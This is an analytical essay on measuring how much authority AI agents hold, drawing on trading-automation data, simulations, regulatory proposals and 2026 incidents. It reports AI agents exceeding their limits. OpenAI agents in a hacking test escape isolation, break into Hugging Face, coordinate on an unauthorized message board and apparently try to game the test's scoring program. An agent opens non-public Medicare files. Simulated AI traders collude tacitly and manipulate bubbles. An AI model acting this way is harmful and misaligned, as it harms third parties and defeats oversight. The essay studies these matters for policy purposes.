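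Survey estimates of how many firms use autonomous agents depend heavily on how the question is worded. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That implies about 58 percent of all the firms had autonomous agents, almost 30 times the British figure for broad autonomy. The two surveys covered different firms, but that can hardly explain most of the gap. An agent that sorts emails unaided, for example, has some autonomy, but few people would call it broad.

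Estimates of agent use in Hong Kong also differ. The city's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30 percent used agents and another 25 percent were running pilots, including for some trading-related activities. A Hong Kong research institute put the figure at 13 percent in work carried out between January and July, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院*. The SFC chose large groups, which may well adopt agents sooner.

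The *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This presumably refers to newer AI systems, not the ordinary trading programs that such firms have run for years.

The evidence therefore suggests that large institutions rarely let agents trade unsupervised, and that most of the influence agents have now would not appear in order records. For example, if an agent does the research and a trader types in the order, the trade appears as manual in CME's data.

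### A simulated run on a fund

Because so few agents are trading, researchers have turned to simulations to study what a market full of them might do. Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik, Agnese Leonello and Ettore Panetti simulated a run on a mutual fund in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank paper that Mint summarized. Each AI investor had to decide whether to keep its money in the fund or withdraw it.

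A made-up example shows why such funds are fragile. A fund holds $100 for 100 investors and pays $1 to anyone who leaves today. To raise the cash quickly, it has to sell assets for 80 cents on the dollar. The remaining assets then grow by 10 percent, and the investors who stay share them.

| Investors who leave | Assets the fund must sell | Later payment to each investor who stays |
|---|---|---|
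| 10 | $12.50 | $1.07 |
| 40 | $50.00 | $0.92 |
| 60 | $75.00 | $0.69 |

Staying is better until about 27 investors have left, and after that everyone does better by leaving. So the right decision depends on what an investor expects the others to do.

The four economists ran their simulation with two kinds of AI. Some investors were Q-learning agents, which know nothing at the start and learn by trial and error. In its simplest form, such an agent keeps an estimate Q of what each action pays, and after each attempt it updates the estimate:

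new Q = old Q + α × (payment received − old Q)

Here α sets how quickly the agent learns. If α is 0.1 and the agent expects $1.05 from staying but receives $0.90, its estimate falls to $1.035. The other investors were large language models, which reasoned about the situation they were given.

Q-learning agents tended to all stay or all leave together. They also tended to leave too readily, sometimes running from a fund healthy enough to survive. This may be because an agent that has lost money by staying stops trying that option, so it never learns that staying has become safe.

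Language models behaved more like the rational investors of economics textbooks and did not rush to withdraw from the fund without a reason. But their predictions of what the others would do differed, so some withdrew while others stayed. These partial withdrawals were harder for the fund to predict.

In the simulation, the same fund with the same finances could therefore face a full run or a partial one, depending on the type of software its investors used. The simulation involved no real money and a much simpler choice than most investors face. The result for language models may also depend on which models the researchers used and how they worded the instructions. Even so, the difference is a good reason to doubt that all AI trading affects markets in the same way. The economists concluded that regulators need to know which AI tools trading rooms use, perhaps through disclosure rules.

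### Collusion without communication

Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with several co-authors, simulated markets in which AI speculators trade on private information. Aldridge and Krawciw summarize three of these studies. In the first, from 2025, speculators that learned by trial and error earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

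In a simplified version with invented numbers, two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | First buys | Second buys | Final price | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
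| Only the second holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both speculators earn more if both hold back, but each can gain by buying extra while the other doesn't. The simulated speculators sometimes solved this problem with a price-trigger strategy. Each one holds back as long as the price behaves as expected, and trades aggressively for a while if the price moves too far, which suggests that one of them has bought extra. In the example, buying extra gains a speculator $2,250 once, but two rounds of competition afterward cost it $4,000.

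The speculators also reached the same outcome through a flaw in how they learned. Roughly, an agent that tries an aggressive trade and has bad luck may drop that strategy for good, even if it would have been profitable on average. If all the agents do this, they all end up trading cautiously without watching or punishing one another.

Other investors lose in either case. In this example, the price moves only halfway to the share's true value when the speculators hold back, compared with two-thirds of the way when they compete. Dou and his co-authors found that prices became less informative and trading became harder.

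A supervisor looking for messages between the firms, or for an instruction to collude, would find nothing. Order records might reveal unusually cautious trading, but only to someone who knew what the speculators knew about the stock. The share of trading that is automated would not distinguish the collusive market from the competitive one, because it would be 100 percent in both.

The later studies looked at price bubbles. In one, learning agents received imperfect signals that a share was overpriced. Depending on market conditions, they either failed to coordinate, which kept prices stable, or learned to ride the bubble together and made it worse.

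In the other, the speculators could plan several steps ahead, and some investors in the market bought after prices rose and sold after they fell. When there was a lot of this trend-following, the speculators learned to create bubbles and profit from them. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes this as coordinating to manipulate the trend-followers.

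These studies are all simulations too, and a learning agent may need a great many practice rounds in a stable market before it settles on such a strategy. Real markets change all the time, and firms replace their programs. The studies show that collusion without communication is possible, but they show little about how likely it is.

### Whether agents would trade alike

The Advisor Perspectives article mentions studies in which AI traders act more rationally than people, which could make markets more efficient and bubbles less likely. *Ex Machina* offers some support, because its language models avoided needless panic and didn't all move together. If agents with varied views replaced people who follow the crowd, crashes might become rarer.

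Much depends on whether the agents differ from one another. In the British survey, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54 percent of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers. Two funds that rent the same model and give it the same news may reach the same conclusion at the same moment, though they might still trade differently if they give it different goals and limits. Language models disagreed with one another in one simulation, which is encouraging but weak evidence that real funds would disagree in a crisis.

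Firms themselves may not fully understand the AI systems they use. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of respondents claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from outside suppliers, and that 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about security.

In April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In Project Logos, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to observe language-model agents in a simulated market and learn which design features make them herd.

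### What supervisors have proposed

Supervisors agree about the risks more than about what to do. The table shows what four of them proposed in 2026.

| Supervisor | Data collection | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ESMA (February) | Nothing new; explains the records that firms must keep | Nothing new; explains the existing pre-trade limits |
| Sarah Breeden, Bank of England (June) | Better monitoring by central banks, using AI; no new reports from firms | Raises market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches as a question |
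| FCA (October) | Reports of serious AI failures and near misses | None yet; plans a framework that covers agents' authority |
| Hong Kong's SFC | No new reports from firms | Expects firms to define what their AI may access and do |

Citigroup's mistyped basket set off a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, which prompted ESMA to review firms' pre-trade limits. ESMA wrote its briefing after that review, and observed that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. The briefing isn't binding, and it mostly applies existing law to new technology. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that ESMA expects firms to consider how AI influences their algorithms when they do their annual self-assessments, although the underlying rules don't mention AI.

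The ESMA document's most useful passage for measuring authority covers changes to an algorithm. Firms must approve, time-stamp and record every material change. ESMA's examples include using an algorithm in new products or markets, changing its risk thresholds, switching to a different supplier, and retraining it. ESMA also warned that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A supervisor who collected these records could see a program's authority grow before it made any extra trades, but firms keep the records to themselves unless a supervisor asks for them.

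Some of ESMA's definitions are hard to apply to AI agents. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a set objective, and wants each strategy to be testable and distinguishable from the others. An agent that pursues one objective with a new method every day could count as one strategy or hundreds. Under India's re-registration rule for programs with hidden logic, an agent that rewrote its strategy every night might need a new registration every day.

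ESMA's stress test also does not measure how much authority a system has. Firms must show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. An agent with permission to sell a whole portfolio would pass easily if it had made only a few trades.

Opinion at the Bank of England has shifted within about a year. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, explored the possible dangers of AI trading in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee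 also raised concerns that month about agents at different institutions reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, presented *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) at a central bankers' conference in June. She accepted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly. She worried that agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way, or drift from the objectives they were given. She also doubted that people could realistically oversee everything an agent does.

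Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read Breeden's speech as a signal that AI needed its own regulation, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. But she said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed."

If a kill switch of the kind she raised stopped all trading, it would need no labels, but it would also stop the people and simpler programs that might be willing to buy. A switch that stopped only faulty agents would have to identify their orders, and neither CME's label nor Europe's algorithm codes show which model an order came from. Either kind would also have to work across trading venues. When CME paused sterling futures in 2016, trading continued elsewhere and the price kept falling.

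The FCA has defended existing rules most clearly. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament in October 2026 that the agency wasn't asking for new powers over AI and would first make full use of the ones it had, according to Legal 500. That position is reasonable while agents trade so little. The FCA can already demand records and punish firms with weak controls, as it did with Citigroup, but it still needs a way to identify which firms to ask for information.

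The FCA receives about a billion rows of trading data a day and is building its own AI agent to monitor some 9,000 smaller firms that report trades, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). This monitoring should help it find suspicious trades sooner, but won't show what the firms' own agents were allowed to do and didn't.

The FCA intends to work with the industry and AI companies on a framework for agents that act on customers' behalf, covering their identity, their delegated authority and who is responsible for them. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorized an agent to act, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Hong Kong's SFC has already said that controls should match an application's permissions and possible impact, and that people need not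 approve every action.

The FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses can reveal that a system has too much authority before it does much damage, as the smaller accidents at Knight and Citigroup could have done. But firms can report only what they notice, and Knight's staff overlooked the emails about its faulty router.

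## Applying the trading methods to AI agents elsewhere, 2024 to 2026

Most AI agents work outside financial markets, where they edit software, search company records, answer customers and book travel. Like trading programs, they act for somebody else within limits that outsiders can't see, so the methods for counting automated orders are a natural starting point for measuring their authority. Some of those methods carry over well, but, as in trading, they count what a system did and leave out what it could have done.

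### Matching the parts

| In trading | For AI agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Action, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email | Orders have a price and a quantity; actions have no common unit |
| Manual order indicator | Record of whether a person approved the action | CME's label covers how an order reached the exchange, not whether anyone approved it |
| Operator ID | Agent identifier | An agent can start other agents, and many copies can run at once |
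| Matching engine | Model provider or online platform that sees the action | Each sees only part of the agent's work |
| Exchange rule | Law, contract or platform condition that could compel reporting | No single rule reaches every agent |

The matching engine is the hardest part to replace. If an agent sends an email from a sales manager's account, the company that supplies the language model can see the draft and the agent's request to send it. The email provider receives a message from the manager's account and may not know that an agent wrote it. Neither company can necessarily tell whether the manager approved the message. Her employer, which runs the agent, is best placed to record all of this, just as a trading firm's own systems hold position limits that are never sent to an exchange.

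CME could compel firms to label their orders because it can punish its members. The European Union's AI Act is probably the closest thing to a general rule for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that the act imposes record-keeping and disclosure duties on certain AI providers. Systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or lending, must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review. An agent that corrects a company's sales figures may not be covered by these duties at all.

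A contract could work sooner. CME collected the manual order indicator as a business requirement before adding it to the rulebook. A model provider could similarly require business customers to report which actions a person approved.

### One instruction and 40 actions

Suppose a manager tells an agent to find out why last month's sales report is wrong and correct it. The agent reads files, queries the sales database, edits a spreadsheet, checks the result and emails two colleagues, taking 40 actions in all. Its software prompts the manager to approve three of these actions, and she does.

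| What to count | Calculation | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, under CME's rule for split orders | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Actions that nobody approved | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Instructions that came from a computer | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Under a rule like CME's, all 40 actions count as automated, including the three the manager approved, because software worked out the steps, as an execution algorithm does for an order that a person typed. Counting instructions instead of actions gives zero automated, because a person started the only task.

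The middle figure depends on how the software divides up the work, though it still looks like the best compromise. If 30 of the unapproved actions were file reads and a newer version of the agent did them all with one command, the total would fall to 11 actions, eight of them unapproved. The automated share would drop from 92.5 to 73 percent, even though the agent had done the same work with the same permissions.

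Counting by task doesn't help much either. In every task, a person approved at least one action and the agent took at least one without approval, so a company could truthfully publish either that 100 percent of tasks had human involvement or that 100 percent had unapproved actions.

Suppose two companies run this agent. One gives it a read-only account on the sales database, and the other gives it an administrator's account that can delete the whole database. Both agents take the same 40 actions and ask for the same three approvals, so every figure in the table is the same for both, even though one mistaken command could destroy the second company's records.

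A complete log of actions wouldn't show the difference, because neither agent has tried to delete anything. Someone would have to check the account's permissions and anything else that could block a delete command. Even if the second company has told its agent in writing never to delete data, that instruction is a weaker limit than a read-only account, because the database would still run the command if the agent sent it.

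Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people are allowed to use delegated power for fewer purposes than they could. Measuring an agent's authority means finding out both what its owner's wishes allow and what its access makes possible.

The owner's wishes are often impossible to list. In an example Kolt discusses, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't name the website, the kinds of transactions the agent may enter, or the customers it may approach. The agent's access is easier to record, because account permissions and spending limits already exist as computer settings.

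### What Anthropic has measured

Some of the most direct evidence on approvals comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study covers sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and requests from customers who build their own agents on Claude.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (top 0.1 percent) | From under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 |
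| Sessions in which new users approved all actions automatically | About 20% |
| The same for experienced users | Over 40% |
| Customers' agents: actions with some apparent human involvement | 73% |
| Customers' agents: actions that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

Of these measures, automatic approval comes closest to measuring delegated authority. A user who turns it on hands over a whole class of decisions in advance, much as a trading firm does when it raises a program's position limit. The figures compare new users with experienced ones, though, so they don't show that individual users doubled their trust in the agent. People who disliked working this way may have stopped using the agent.

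Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have replaced some advance approval with watching and stepping in. A record of approvals would not show this supervision. In the sales report example, the share would be 92.5 percent whether the manager watched every step or was away.

Only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible, but that is still 8,000 in every million. The figure counts only what agents did, so it doesn't reflect an agent's ability to delete a database if the agent has never used it. Anthropic could follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but it had to judge many other actions out of context because it saw its customers' agents one request at a time and couldn't reliably join the requests into whole tasks.

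In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads." The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, so it may still need approval for some decisions on projects it leads.

Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Trading firms also label their own orders, but CME can compare the labels with each trader's behavior and penalize mistakes. Outsiders have no comparable way to check the index. A rating error would have to be very large to explain a rise of 25 points in six months, but the rating standard could have shifted if the company used a newer model for the later ratings.

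A share like this can also rise without people giving up any work. Suppose people lead 99 of a laboratory's 100 projects and Claude leads one. If the laboratory adds 34 small projects led by Claude, Claude's share rises to 35 of 134, or 26 percent, while people still lead the same 99. Weighting projects by cost or hours would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Whether an agent leads research is a poor indicator of what it can access. Claude could lead a project inside a closed test system and be unable to affect anything outside it, while another agent that only answers routine questions might hold the password to a customer database.

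### Identifiers and public records

Alan Chan and co-authors have worked on how to tell whether an AI agent is present. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), as Kolt summarizes it, proposes identifiers that indicate an agent's involvement in an activity, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, which others could use to look up information about it. Without such an identifier, an investigator may not know whom to ask after an accident, and the people affected may not know whom to contact to shut the system down.

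Kolt also cites Jonathan Zittrain, who compared abandoned agents to space junk that stays in orbit after everyone has forgotten who launched it. A good identifier would at least preserve a record of who launched the agent. In finance, Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* predicts "Know Your Agent" rules that would add to firms' compliance costs.

Unlike the algorithm codes in European trade reports, an agent identifier would need to mean the same thing to the model provider, the platform and the investigator. It would also need to cover agents that other agents create. Kolt points out that AutoGPT, an early agent released in 2023, could already start helper agents, and that each one raises the question of who authorized it. If a parent agent with read-only access starts a helper that has an administrator's account, the parent's identifier alone would be misleading.

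Even with a perfect identifier, an investigator can learn only who acted, not how much authority they had. One remedy would be to attach the agent's limits to each request. Albert Kyle, one of the economists who sorted the E-mini accounts after the 2010 crash, has proposed something similar for stock orders. Each order would include the maximum speed at which it may trade, as Frazier (2024) describes in *Selling Spirals*. The exchange would then receive one of the limits that now stay inside the trader's program. A database could likewise receive a spending cap or a list of permitted commands with an agent's request, although the database's operator would have to trust whoever wrote the list.

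The AI Agent Index collects public documents about agents rather than records of their actions. Its 2025 edition, which academic researchers published in February 2026, covers 30 products. Of the 13 with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from its underlying model. This is useful evidence about disclosure, but the index describes products as their makers offer them, and a customer can give the same product a read-only account or an administrator's account. The index therefore resembles a catalog of trading software more than a register of the limits that trading firms have set.

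### Two incidents in 2026

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government received notice 84 days later, on September 10.

Those two dates don't separate the time it took somebody to notice from the time it took them to tell the government. The distinction matters for any reporting rule, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't apply to incidents the company hasn't discovered.

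Everyone with a screen could see prices collapse on May 6, 2010, but an AI agent's actions may be harder to notice. An agent that opens a file may leave it unchanged. A website's log will normally record an agent's request, but the person reading the log may have no reason to suspect that an AI agent sent it, or that the agent was acting outside its instructions.

The second incident became known sooner. From July 11 to 13, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered four days later, on July 20, that its own agents were probably responsible.

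On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent reconstruction of the attack, which had ended 44 days earlier. Working from the agents' records, it found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also examined the agents' reasoning and judged that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

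METR's investigation resembles Kirilenko and colleagues' work on the E-mini, but with much richer records, because METR could study communication among the agents as well as their actions. Reading the 70,000 items at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take one person about 146 days, so an investigation on this scale almost certainly needs software to sort and search them.

The counts are probably more reliable than the finding about motive. Kolt warns that the intermediate reasoning an AI system writes down may not reflect how it reached a decision. But the figure of 700 depends on what METR counted as joining, just as the number of high-frequency traders in 2010 depended on how the researchers defined them.

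The incident shows why agents need separate identifiers. If all 1,200 had shared one code for the underlying model, investigators could not have used that code to tell the 700 that joined from the roughly 500 that didn't. Identifiers on the agents' outgoing requests might also have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. But OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, so it had little reason to label requests they weren't supposed to be able to send.

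It also exposes a flaw in relying on permission settings. A list of the agents' intended permissions would have shown no access to Hugging Face. Knight Capital's position limit looked similarly strict, but it wasn't connected to the router. Measuring authority therefore has to include testing whether the limits hold, by having the agent or a tester try a forbidden action in a safe copy of the system.

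### What people take from the comparison

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the 2010 flash crash as a case study of a feedback loop, in which each program's actions change the conditions that the others respond to. They argue that competition pushed trading firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, and that fast AI agents could cause similar trouble elsewhere. They recommend learning from financial market regulation.

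Their comparison is good, but it covers only how failures spread. They warn that a small change, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly change how a whole system behaves. The simple model of the 2010 sale has such a threshold. Once fast traders resell each contract often enough, the algorithm's selling no longer levels off. A steady rise in the automated share would not show where such a threshold lies.

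Agents outside markets may affect each other in quite different ways. Trading programs mostly did so through prices and volume, which everyone could see. OpenAI's agents used a message board that their developer hadn't approved. Someone monitoring only agents' actions on outside systems would have missed those messages.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes between harms that follow directly from one cause and harms that emerge from feedback among parts that each seem to work as intended. An agent deleting a database is a direct harm, and a read-only account prevents it. When trading firms paused simultaneously in 2010, the harm came from feedback, and checking each firm's permissions separately would not have revealed the danger.

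Frazier draws a different lesson, that regulators should know which institutions rely on which AI models. He cites a warning from Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, that a small market fall could become a crash if many firms used the same model or data. The economist Tyler Cowen replies that the number of models will grow and firms will profit from using different ones. Outside finance, that variety has been slow to appear. Most products in the AI Agent Index ran on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Agents that share a model could still behave differently if they have different tools and instructions, so regulators would need to know more than which model an agent uses.

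Frazier's account of 2010 is less convincing. He writes that a few algorithms "misread" the market and that human intervention recovered the losses, which doesn't fit the joint report's findings about the order without a price limit and the automatic pause. The difference matters for AI agents because a better model would address misreading, but a missing limit can be just as dangerous with a very good model.

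Kolt compares AI agents with human agents such as lawyers and company directors, whose duties courts have worked out over centuries. He doesn't rely on trading, but his doubts about monitoring apply to any system modeled on an exchange's records. Agents may act too fast and in too many places for people to follow, and much of their work is hard to judge even afterward. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may share the same faults. He also notes that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them, which is true of audit trails as well.

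### Objections and replies

Every E-mini order passes through one matching engine, but no single system records all the actions of AI agents, which are scattered across model providers, websites and company networks. Some models are also free to download, and when someone runs one privately, no provider can observe its use. American stock trading was scattered too, but the SEC could make every broker and exchange report to the Consolidated Audit Trail. No regulator has such power over everyone who runs an AI agent. One provider's figures can still show a trend among its own customers, but they are not a total for all agents. The New York Stock Exchange's program trading reports became misleading when read as totals, because most trading had moved elsewhere.

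A futures order has a fixed format with a price, a quantity and a label, but AI agents' actions have no fully equivalent standard. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to call outside tools. This makes their actions easier to collect, though the actions still differ in importance. A tool's supplier can mark it as read-only or potentially destructive, which helps show what a call could do. But the supplier writes that mark, and under the protocol's specification, software should not rely on it unless the supplier is trustworthy. The mark also helps little with a general tool that runs any command, because the same tool can list the files in a folder or erase them.

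**Some agent actions can't be undone.** Exchanges canceled the most extreme trades of the 2010 crash, but nobody can make a stranger forget a medical file. This difference is real but smaller than it seems. Other investors who sold cheaply in that crash had to accept their losses, as Knight did in 2012, and many actions on computers are easier to reverse than those trades if someone has kept a backup. Chan and co-authors have also proposed rollbacks, which would let a service undo what an agent did. When an action can't be undone, counting it afterward is of limited use, and it is better to set limits beforehand, as pre-trade risk limits do for trades.

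An agent's log may contain a patient's questions, a company's plans or somebody's email, so publishing the log or sending all of it to a regulator would often do harm. Kolt adds that people outside the leading AI companies have little information even about how the systems work. The fight over Regulation AT suggests that companies would resist handing over logs at least as strongly as trading firms resisted handing over source code.

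A regulator could, however, measure authority without collecting whole logs. It could ask for the number of agents with administrator access, the share that must seek approval before deleting data, and the largest sum any of them can spend, none of which would include customers' words. Frazier reports that Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, has proposed a more private arrangement for markets, in which large institutions would send regulators encrypted information about their plans without identifying themselves. The regulator could then watch for dangerous patterns across all the institutions. The drawback for overseeing AI agents is that an anonymous report can show that some company's agents have too much access without identifying the company.

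Brokers began reporting stock orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail ten years after the SEC proposed it. If a similar project for AI agents took as long, it would probably describe a kind of agent that nobody used any more, given how far Anthropic's index rose in six months.

The manual order indicator is a better model for introducing a measure quickly. CME required it 13 months after the flash crash, by adding one field to messages that firms were already sending. AI agents can produce detailed records automatically, as Kolt notes, so a company could add a field for human approval without building a new system. Keeping the definition fixed would be harder. CME's definition of an automated order lasted more than seven years, but one based on how today's agents work might not last two. Questions about what an agent can delete, how much it can spend and whether anyone must approve its actions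 first would still apply after its underlying model changed.
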